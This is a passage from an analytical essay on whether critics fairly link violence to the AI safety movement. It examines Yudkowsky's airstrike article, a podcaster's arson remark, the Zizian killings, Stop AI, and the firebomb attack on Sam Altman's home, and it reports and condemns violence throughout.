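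"Nutpicking" means choosing the worst member of a group to stand for it. The word comes from American political blogging, where a writer could usually find a deranged comment under an opponent's post and present it as what the other side thought. Unlike a weak man, which offers an argument to refute, a "nut" only has to be embarrassing. David Martosko came close to nutpicking when he argued against the Sierra Club by citing one board member's remark about terrorism, though a board member does speak for a group more than a stranger does.

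One genuine example is enough to show that some people in a movement talk this way. An accuser who claims that the movement shares the speaker's goals needs evidence that the speaker leads it or that others in it agree.

### The airstrike article

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it. In a March 29 article in TIME, he called the pause better than nothing but far too little to stop an AI that would kill "literally everyone on Earth".

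He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that do this work) and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods became more efficient. Militaries would get no exemption.

Yudkowsky then wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. Air forces would carry out the strikes on government orders, and nowhere in the article did he ask readers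 to attack anything.

Opponents soon condensed the article. Shapira recalls in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that Marc Andreessen was among those who described it at the time as a call for violence. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the airstrike sentence correctly, then reduces the proposal to "data centers should be bombed". Pirate Wires shortens it further in the headline *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, although the article itself reproduces the passage on nuclear risk and repeats "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals.

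These versions keep the airstrike, which is the most startling part of Yudkowsky's actual proposal, but omit the treaty and the governments. "Data centers should be bombed" leaves out who would do the bombing and which data centres would be targeted, so a reader can imagine a private individual attacking a local one. Yudkowsky's target was a facility built in defiance of an international ban that did not exist and that he did not expect anyone to adopt.

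Some readers went further and thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered in notes posted on Twitter on March 30 and 31 that he meant a nuclear exchange the other country might start in retaliation for a conventional airstrike. He wanted to keep the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The wording in TIME supports him, since being willing to risk a nuclear exchange is different from being willing to start one. Tan reports him as saying that the risk of nuclear exchange is "preferable to a training run completing", which is blunt but close to accurate.

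Yudkowsky mainly answered the charge of violence by saying that all law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and if they try to escape, someone may shoot them. The sanctions behind a treaty may starve families. He said he had spelled out the harm his proposal could do so that critics could argue it wasn't justified. He also thought the difference between lawful and unlawful force mattered even when a law was bad. For example, he thinks many local building restrictions are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them.

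Most people draw the same line, and wouldn't say that someone who supports a war, or armed guards at a dam, is inviting strangers to start shooting. John Alioto, an AI engineer who debated Shapira in April 2026, thought the article's language violent. But he said it was "not a call for vigilante justice" and did not hold Yudkowsky responsible for the attack on Altman's home. Yudkowsky also warned that describing a call for law and treaty as a call for violence "may even encourage actual terrorism". He didn't explain how, but an unstable person who hears from all sides that a famous thinker wants data centres bombed might well believe it.

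### The criticism that survives

The distinction between states and vigilantes does not answer Alioto's best objection, which concerned countries that never sign the treaty. A government that joins accepts enforcement, but bombing one that stayed out, and so broke no promise, looks more like war than policing. Alioto imagined France declining to join and building a data centre in Paris. The article makes no exception for allies or for the people who work in the building, and it does not require the coalition to vote before a strike.

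Shapira had been defending the proposal as an ordinary case of enforced international law, but he conceded that if only the United States and China signed and then bombed everyone else's data centres, one could call that "egregiously, excessively violent". He thought the plan needed many more than two signatories.

Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2023. He accepted that most agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only their signatories, and he called a threat to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that raid, so although it shows that states carry out such strikes, it is poor evidence that they are legal. His appeal to lawful force works well when the target is a signatory that cheats, but much less well when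 it is a country that never agreed.

The article's condition for a strike was also loose. It described GPU clusters as the places where companies refine the most powerful AIs, but required only that a country outside the agreement be "building" a cluster. In the notes two days later, the target was a data centre "that might kill everyone on Earth". That rule is narrower and more defensible, but it did not appear in the magazine article.

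A deeper problem with the nuclear passage is that its policy depends on Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, which many people who take the danger seriously do not share. He ranks extinction as worse than nuclear war, which is easy to accept because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but this ranking does not settle how much risk of nuclear war to accept in order to avoid extinction. Suppose that bombing a data centre carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. If leaving it alone carries a 90% risk of extinction, the strike is easy to defend. If leaving it alone carries a one in a thousand risk, the strike is reckless even for someone who thinks extinction is fifty times as bad as nuclear war.

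Alioto also objected to publishing such language at all. He advised taking it to presidents in private, because a mass audience will include people who misunderstand it. This is a reasonable worry about tone, but the public should hear about a proposal to risk war before governments adopt it. Yudkowsky also had reason to be explicit, because a threat only deters a country that knows about it. Alioto's term "violent rhetoric" was also too broad to work as a condemnation. When Shapira pressed him, he applied it to a policy of shooting intruders who get close to vital infrastructure, and added that the policy was justified.

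Yudkowsky is one of the most influential writers on AI risk, and his article came up at a White House press briefing, so critics who answer it aren't nutpicking. The article is fair evidence about him and anyone who endorses it. But he wrote it to explain why he would not sign the moderates' letter, so it is strange evidence against the people who did sign. He also isn't a member of PauseAI, as Shapira points out. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to him. In a forum thread with the same title as the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one commenter was alarmed that "a very prominent member of the community" wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter thought it was time to take seriously the case against "naive utilitarianism", which here means doing drastic things because a calculation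 of consequences seems to favour them.

### "Burn them down"

John Sherman, a Peabody Award-winning former journalist, started the podcast *For Humanity* in late 2023 after reading about extinction risk. It gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and policy work, then hired him to explain the subject to a mass audience. According to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, he was discussing the job on air by May 12, 2025.

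Soon afterwards, opponents were passing around a compilation of clips from the podcast. In the worst clip, Sherman talked of people who would "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". Tan writes that Sherman said people "should" do this, but Sherman's defenders understood him to mean that members of the public *would* do it if they grasped how great the danger was.

The sentence is a call for arson if the word is "should" and a prediction about an angry public if it is "would". People make similar predictions about banks and landlords. But a speaker who predicts arson and sounds as if he would understand it gives it some approval, and a listener who already believes the danger is that great may conclude that he is one of the people being described. American courts would not treat either version as incitement, which requires a call for lawless action in the very near future.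 An organisation choosing its public voice can reasonably set a higher standard than a criminal court.

The Center dismissed Sherman, a recent hire, and publicly announced the decision. Shapira spread the news on Twitter, and a number of effective altruists were dismayed. Some thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign and made its critics' complaint look valid. Others answered that a group trying to get laws passed depends on allies, and that a remark like this makes every colleague's job harder, so Sherman might fit better somewhere else. A few thought that anyone with a large audience has to consider its most troubled members. I think the last two arguments are stronger for any lobbying group, because lobbyists who have to begin each meeting by explaining a joke or a prediction about arson have less time to make their case.

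For a while, Sherman officially spoke for the Center for AI Safety. Its press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, called him its "national spokesperson". The release also quoted his description of extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", so his tone can hardly have surprised the Center. If he made the remark about burning laboratories before he joined, the Center's fault was careless vetting. If he made it as spokesperson, critics could fairly treat it as the Center's message until the Center disowned it.

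Once the Center for AI Safety had fired the spokesperson, it was no longer fair to attribute his remark to the Center. Yet in April 2026 Tan attributed it to "the Center for AI Safety's national spokesperson" and did not mention the firing. Ron Arnold once demanded this kind of disavowal from the Sierra Club. The Center disowned its spokesperson quickly and lost some goodwill among its own supporters, but the quotation kept circulating with the Center's name attached.

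Sherman had represented the Center, but he never represented the wider movement in that way, and he does not speak for everyone he has interviewed. His guests include Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, whom he interviewed for a 2024 documentary, and Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress, who came on the podcast in December 2025. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views. Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticises Elmore's part in the documentary for "raising the stakes about doom" but adds that Elmore never advocates violence, a distinction more of the movement's critics could make.

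### An invitation to bomb a data centre

Safety advocates also collect damaging quotations. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, written after the attack on Altman's home, Zvi reproduces a string of hostile posts, many from a thread Yudkowsky had started to collect them. In one, a user called L3 Tweet Engineer replied to Elmore, "Why don't you go bomb a data center?" and ended by telling her to "go make it happen".

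A safety advocate could quote the post accurately and still mislead readers by writing that an opponent had urged an activist to bomb a data centre. The post opens with the condition "If you're such a good person, and stopping AI is so important", which makes it a taunt. Its writer wanted to show that Elmore didn't believe her own warnings, and probably didn't want anyone to blow up a data centre. Zvi reads it this way and calls it a trap, because anyone who says yes is a monster and anyone who says no looks insincere. A taunt can still be dangerous, and if Sherman should have thought about his most unstable listener, so should someone who tells a frightened person to go and bomb something.

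The account also represents accelerationists poorly. It has a joke name and holds no known office, and Zvi says only that people who argue like this are "often" accelerationists. The post helps show that the taunt exists, which is mainly what Zvi uses it for. Holding the post against Sriram Krishnan or Andreessen Horowitz would be nutpicking.

Zvi also makes the more serious charge that some accelerationists have called for violence against AI's opponents, on the theory that anyone who delays a cure for disease is a murderer. An anonymous taunt can't support that. Andreessen's manifesto, which calls preventable deaths "a form of murder", is much better evidence for the theory, because the wording is exact and he is the best-known accelerationist. But he does not call for violence against the people who cause delay. Zvi asks people who fear AI to stop calling its developers murderers, even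 when they think the word is accurate. It would be reasonable to ask Andreessen to do the same for people who want to slow AI down.

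## The Zizians and the rationalist community

The Zizians are a small group that grew out of the rationalist community and shared its concern about AI. Prosecutors accuse members of murder, and six people died in events connected with the group between November 2022 and January 2025. John Sherman, by contrast, lost a job for talking about burning laboratories, though nobody had burned one. The Zizian case is the deadliest episode near the AI safety movement, so it is a good test of how readily opponents exploit a violent fringe.

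### Six deaths

Jack LaSota, a programmer and transgender woman known as Ziz, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. PBS's *A timeline of cultlike 'Zizian' group tied to killing* (2025), an Associated Press chronology, begins its account of her there in 2016. Housing was expensive, and she and some friends began living on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska. When they gave up the boats, Curtis Lind, who had docked in the same harbour, let them move onto a lot he owned in Vallejo. He later sued them for unpaid rent.

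Lind said a group attacked him there in November 2022, when he was 80. They stabbed him repeatedly, ran a sword through him and blinded him in one eye. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Someone stabbed Lind to death outside the property on January 17, 2025, before he could testify against the alleged attackers.

Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve 2022. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026. According to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, is certain she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but said, "We don't have a smoking gun." She denies it. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that she has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself. That is hard to reconcile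 with the police finding no gun at the scene.

Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents stopped a car on a Vermont highway. Investigators say that the driver, Teresa Youngblut, fired without warning at an agent, David Maland, who died of a single wound to the neck. They say another agent then wounded Youngblut and killed her passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt, who was trying to draw a gun. Youngblut's lawyer stresses that the shooting came near the end of a 36-minute stop, after agents had forced the pair out of the car, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). The agents had stopped them because a database listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, but NHPR's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) notes that the database was wrong.

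The evidence connecting these events consists mostly of personal ties between the people involved. Prosecutors say Michelle Zajko supplied the gun that killed Maland. Youngblut appears to have sought a marriage licence with Maximilian Snyder, who is charged with killing Lind. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that all seven defendants were in jail awaiting trial in February 2026, and later reports record no conviction for any of the deaths.

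| Defendant | Main accusation | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attacking Lind in 2022 and so causing Borhanian's death | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murdering Lind in 2025 | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty; court heard disputes over evidence in September 2026 |
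| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents | Charged in June 2026; denies it |
| Jack LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive | Pleaded not guilty; preparing to represent herself in November 2026 |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing offences in Maryland | Charges pending in June 2026 |

LaSota and Zajko face the same kinds of state charges in Maryland as Blank. In the spring of 2026, a judge ordered an evaluation of LaSota's fitness for trial, and in November Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself. Nobody has charged her with any of the killings, although the group is named after her.

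Read (2025) overstated the case in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* when he wrote that the group was implicated in "at least six murders". Two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were members of the group shot by people outside it. Prosecutors treat Borhanian's death as murder on the theory that her companions provoked Lind into defending himself, but the charges against Youngblut do not include Bauckholt's death.

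No report describes a connection between AI and the four outsiders who died, and the suggested motives have little to do with AI. Lind had a dispute with the group over rent and was about to testify. Rouse would not guess at a motive for the Zajko killings, but unnamed sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michelle, an only child, may have expected to inherit an estate worth several million dollars. Maland died at a traffic stop. The group's beliefs may still have mattered, since people who think they must never give way could turn a quarrel with a landlord into violence.

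### What the group took from rationalism

LaSota's circle drew on timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, more than on any other rationalist idea. Under causal decision theory, the usual alternative, people should choose the act with the best future effects. Timeless decision theory requires them to choose as if their choice also determined any correct prediction already made about it.

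To see the difference, suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $10,000. Once the demand arrives, paying saves $9,000, so a causal reasoner pays. But if the blackmailer is good at predicting who will pay and threatens only them, someone who would always refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. Always refusing can therefore be the best policy, even though refusing looks foolish once a demand has arrived.

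LaSota's circle took this to require resolute resistance to whatever they saw as a moral wrong. But the theory supports refusing a threat only when the person making it can predict the refusal and would back down because of it. A landlord suing for back rent has a claim that a court can enforce whether or not the tenants plan to resist. The theory also doesn't determine what is wrong, and refusing to pay a blackmailer is different from attacking one. Most of the premises needed to justify a stabbing have to come from outside Yudkowsky's paper.

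The group regarded eating meat as a grave wrong. Many rationalists and effective altruists also worry about animal suffering, but LaSota's circle accused AI safety researchers of ignoring animals while trying to make AI friendly to humans. The group shared the community's fear that AI would shape the future of every creature that can suffer, but disagreed with it about who should deal with the problem.

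The Zizians also had beliefs of their own. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and that each half could be good or evil. The group also practised a form of sleep deprivation meant to let one half of the brain sleep at a time. After a member died by suicide in 2018, an anonymous rationalist blamed this practice, and LaSota wrote that the member had not done it correctly.

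### The 2019 protest and the break

LaSota fell out with two organisations at the centre of the community: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on the risks of advanced AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clearer thinking. LaSota and her friends accused both of discriminating against transgender women and misusing donors' money.

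In November 2019 LaSota, Borhanian and two others protested at a CFAR event at a retreat in Occidental, California. LaSota and Borhanian wore robes and masks, and some attendees felt threatened. After an emergency call, police wrongly believed that the protesters were armed. Children were staying at the retreat for another event, and a SWAT team evacuated the site after officers mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet. The protesters accused CFAR staff of making a false report and sued the county over their arrests, but a court dismissed the suit. One of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanours in 2026, and told Rolling Stone that they had cut contact with the other three before the first attack on Lind. No report has tied that person to the killings.

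Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, had already tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns. After the protest, an anonymous rationalist published a warning, calling the group a cult and naming it the "Zizians". LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends are a cult. According to WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*, Zajko defended LaSota in an open letter in 2025 and told the public it was "being lied to".

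The order of events matters when assigning blame to the community. Its members had shut LaSota out and publicly warned against her group about three years before the first death, so they were not reacting to a crime wave. This was about as much as Ron Arnold could have asked of the Sierra Club. PauseAI did not exist until 2023. However, the committee admitted LaSota to the fellowship over a founder's objection, and critics can fairly ask why.

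Some ties to the rationalist community remained after the break. Bauckholt, a gifted mathematician who worked as a trader in New York, became interested in the community after attending a CFAR event in 2019, and reportedly stopped speaking to friends in 2023. After his arrest, Snyder dictated to reporters a letter addressed to Yudkowsky, calling himself a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

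### Why such a group formed there

Some of the harshest criticism of the Zizians has come from inside the community. Salamon compared their beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. A CFAR employee said that LaSota sought out transgender women, most of them somewhat autistic, who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". A movement that draws clever young people to an expensive city, away from their families, will include more than a few who fit that description.

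In a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan, a writer who belongs to the community, looked at several of its troubled groups. Brennan argued that Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant and let them help shape humanity's future. Ordinary meetings of people who like to argue cannot deliver that, so some disappointed readers are open to a leader who says she can. Brennan also thought that isolation made these groups worse, because no outsiders were around to find their ideas odd.

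This is plausible, and it would be a reason for rationalists to keep jobs and friends outside the movement. But a study that selects groups because they went wrong cannot show how often similar groups do. Many rationalists share houses and discuss the end of the world without hurting anyone. Someone would have to count the harmless groups too to know whether rationalism produces more dangerous groups than, say, yoga or Marxism does.

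### From the Zizians to everyone else

The first political uses of the Vermont shooting concerned immigration. Read notes that the New York Post initially reported that a Border Patrol agent had died during a stop with a "migrant suspect", and he imagined the right-wing press salivating over the story. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House homeland security committee, issued a statement mourning Maland as someone on the front lines of the "border crisis".

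When reporters identified the group, their emphasis shifted to its members' gender and diet. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the writer Andy Ngo's description of "highly educated trans vegan 'rationalists'" with fringe beliefs about transhumanism and animal rights. His description did not mention AI safety, which suggests that he was not trying to defeat an AI bill.

Read's newsletter of January 31, 2025 made the clearest connection between the group and the wider community. He called the Zizians a "Rationalist cult", which treats them as part of the community. This is right about where the group came from but leaves readers unaware that the rationalists had thrown it out. He also asked why rationalism had been "a breeding ground for so many cult-like objects", a causal question that is close to Brennan's and deserves the same answer. On the same day Reason, which had published Arnold's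 article on ecoterrorism 42 years earlier, made the weaker and accurate claim of a link in its headline, "California's Rationalist-Linked Death Cult".

AI became more prominent in later headlines. The Guardian's headline on March 5 began "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future" and then mentioned the six deaths. In May, the San Francisco Chronicle wrote about psychiatric crises among "AI doomsdayers". The New York Times used "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started" on July 6, and the next day The Times of India called the group an "AI cult". The Guardian and The New York Times mentioned fear of AI and then the killings, leaving readers to connect them, without stating that one caused the other. Their headlines also come close to the implication link, the idea that a person who truly wants to save the world from AI will end up killing for it. Someone who read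 only the headline would be unlikely to guess that the dead included a landlord and a couple in their late sixties or seventies.

Nobody seems to have used the financial link. It was the Zizians who accused the rationalist organisations of misusing donors' money.

The Associated Press was more careful. Its February 2026 report, which WHYY carried, says that outsiders call the group "Zizians" and that its members "appear to share" radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. The AP listed AI last and did not present it as the motive. An earlier WHYY report, *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence*, said that officials had offered few details. Neither the AP nor the police and prosecutors cited in its reports treated AI safety groups as suspects.

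Even careful coverage of a group can affect people at its edges. The Maryland trooper who arrested LaSota, Zajko and Blank in February 2025 testified that a dispatcher had told him about an AP article published the day before, and that it had heightened his suspicions. He had good reason to be suspicious, since the three wore tactical gear with ammunition on their belts. But Blank's lawyer has since argued that Blank "should not be detained because of the company in which he was arrested", so a court has had to consider guilt by association within the group.

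### Little sign of the industry

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen likened the AI risk movement to the Manson Family. Three of the six people whose deaths have been linked to the Zizians had already died by then, though few outsiders had heard of the group. Newspapers later compared the Zizians to the Manson Family too. Events partly bore out Andreessen's warning, giving him more reason than most to say he had been right, but the movement he called a cult had expelled the Zizians.

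Yet there is little evidence that Andreessen, the AI companies or their political allies deliberately used the killings. When David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, ten months after the Vermont shooting, he cited a map of donors as evidence. In an April 2026 post, Sriram Krishnan blamed a book. Individual accelerationists may well have mentioned the Zizians in posts that newspapers didn't report, but the dated examples come mostly from journalists, who had an extraordinary story to tell and no obvious stake in AI regulation.

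This counts against the idea that the industry exploits every available extremist. California was debating SB 53 that year, and a campaign to frighten legislators away from safety advocates could have publicized the killings of four outsiders. The accelerationists may have felt no need to because the new administration was already on their side, and the story took a long time to explain. They also may not have been frightened themselves, since the Zizians' alleged victims were a landlord, a border agent and one member's parents, which gave AI company leaders no reason to think they would be targeted.

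## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the blame that followed

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after learning that an activist might want to hurt its employees. The activist, Sam Kirchner, had cofounded Stop AI, a group that blocked the company's doors to try to end its work. Less than five months later, prosecutors say, a young man who feared human extinction threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These two events gave AI executives a reason to fear for their own safety, which the Zizian killings had not obviously done. They also gave the safety movement's critics stronger material than a book title or a podcast clip, and some of the critics claimed more than the facts support.

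### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI had only four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to a count cited in Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. The article also reproduces the group's account of that week. According to that account, Kirchner assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. He also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it on people who build AI. Stop AI kept him away from the money, expelled him and told the police. Kirchner accepted responsibility later the same day, and members did not think he was an immediate danger. On the morning of November 21 they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, so they warned the security departments of the big AI companies and named him in public.

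OpenAI told its staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo, although a senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity". Later, more alarming reports said that callers had told the police Kirchner was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and that the police had warned he might be armed. Stop AI had written that it knew of no specific threat. Either the callers knew something that the group left out, or the story was exaggerated as people repeated it.

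Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes a press conference at which Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, used the livestream to ask him to get in touch. Nobody has accused him of attacking anyone at an AI company.

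In this case the membership link is indisputable, because Kirchner helped found Stop AI. But the group also reported him to the police and warned the people he might hurt, which is much more than the disavowals Ron Arnold demanded of the Sierra Club.

Its language over the previous year is harder to defend. In September 2024 the other founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if AI developers faced precautions proportional to the danger they pose, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The group said its blockades were meant to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". At one protest, according to City Journal, a conservative magazine, someone dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. The robot was the killer, so the sketch is weak evidence that the protesters wanted to hurt anyone. Reichstadter's sentence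 is much worse, because it presents shooting developers as a proportionate response.

According to City Journal, Kirchner and his group presented "the near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin". Kirchner's recorded statements are more mixed. In October 2024 he said on John Sherman's podcast that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead, but he also said he wanted to find an aggressive prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder. That idea is wild, but it suggests he still expected something from the courts. After Kirchner vanished, Sherman publicly begged him not to do anything violent and deleted the episode, but Weiss-Blatt had already downloaded a copy.

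Stop AI later claimed that it had removed both founders in 2025. This is consistent with all other reporting on Kirchner, but it is doubtful for Reichstadter, because Gazetteer SF described him in 2026 as "currently affiliated with Stop AI" and saw him speak at the group's press conference.

### The firebomb and the prosecution

*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), sets out the federal case against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, he allegedly threw a lit incendiary device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m., he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

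He was carrying a three-part document, and that day he apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He added that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he must "lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign and redeem himself.

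Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law covers incendiary devices. The first charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to ten, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Three days into the investigation, U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

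The state's charges are more serious. The San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026) also lists several counts of arson and of possessing or using a destructive device. The office alleges that the defendant travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife and a list of targets.

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he has autism and a history of mental illness, and that he worked at a pizzeria while attending community college. She accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to win a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. "Vandalism" understates setting a fire at an occupied home before dawn, particularly if the accused wrote that he meant to kill the owner. In July 2026 Ward made a more serious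 point, that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis makes him eligible for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which the state would have to show enough evidence for a trial.

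Ward also told reporters that her client "has been publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to Newsday (2026). A defence lawyer would naturally say this, but it is awkward for people who really do advocate peaceful measures. PauseAI was trying to show that he had almost nothing to do with the group while his lawyer was describing him as the same kind of advocate.

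People soon mentioned two shootings alongside the firebomb. One happened two days after the attack, and OpenAI said it was unconnected. The other happened four days before the attack, in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 rounds into the front door of a city councilman, Ron Gibson, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson's eight-year-old son was in the house. The note suggests a dispute over local construction and doesn't mention extinction. Many Americans oppose data centres without having any view about superhuman AI.

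### Accusations and replies

Within hours of the attack, Altman published a blog post about the threats against him, with a photograph of his husband and their toddler, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Others then looked for someone besides the attacker to blame. Sriram Krishnan at the White House blamed "the doomers", and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some ideas about AI have consequences.

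Weiss-Blatt had more grounds than either to say she had predicted the attack. In December 2024, sixteen months before it happened, she had asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". After the attack she told Goldman that the warning signs "were there all along", and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to escape blame for the results. She was accusing them of helping to cause the attack, so her argument didn't depend on the suspect belonging to any group. In her Techdirt article, she had even told readers not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI.

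She was right that someone frightened of extinction might attack an AI company's leader, though Stop AI does not seem to have radicalized him. By the group's account, Moreno-Gama joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he posted nothing more. This is decent evidence that the group enforced its rule against violent talk. In hindsight the question was also a warning, but strangers on a forum had very little to report.

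The moderates quickly condemned the attack. The same day, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US flew to Washington that week for a demonstration at the Capitol and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, people were asking her about the firebomb. She told Goldman that she had been "really smeared with a connection to this event", and that she was now going back and forth between work she was proud of and commenting on a crime. Responding to such accusations takes time away from lobbying, even when nobody believes them. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said some members were anxious about the association, but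 that nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) makes the same argument at greater length, warning that without organised, peaceful movements there would be isolated and desperate individuals with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the attack cannot confirm it, because Moreno-Gama had found two such groups and neither held him back. Anyone the groups did hold back would not have carried out an attack, so reporters would not have heard of them.

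Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher at Bath, distinguished groups that want to destroy technology by force from groups that want regulation or a pause. "I think it's easy to conflate all of these groups," he told Goldman. He advised people to engage with AI's critics instead of dismissing them as technophobes, and cited the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines after nobody listened to their complaints. Lubrano's distinction is useful because anyone can apply it by looking at what a group asks for and what it does. His Luddite example is less useful here because it may explain why a movement turns violent, but Moreno-Gama acted alone, as far as the charges show.

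Safety advocates could also point to the companies' own forecasts. When Kaufmyn explained why she had blocked OpenAI's gates in 2025, she cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". His words had helped move at least one activist to break the law, though peacefully. PauseAI also notes in its statement that many AI developers share its concern. If warning of extinction makes someone responsible for arson, then Altman is partly responsible for the fire at his own gate, which is absurd.

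Weiss-Blatt could reply that describing a worst case is different from predicting it, and that Yudkowsky insists year after year that doom is nearly certain. That distinction is fair, but her charge would then apply only to people who present extinction as almost inevitable, and most of the researchers and policy groups who ask for testing and regulation don't do that.

### Garry Tan's essay, claim by claim

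Garry Tan made the fullest case against the movement. He invests in startups through Y Combinator, which Altman once ran, so he may well have been frightened for someone he knew. His essay combines the suspect's own words with charges against PauseAI, its donors, Yudkowsky and the press. Some of the charges are sound, but readers have to judge each one separately.

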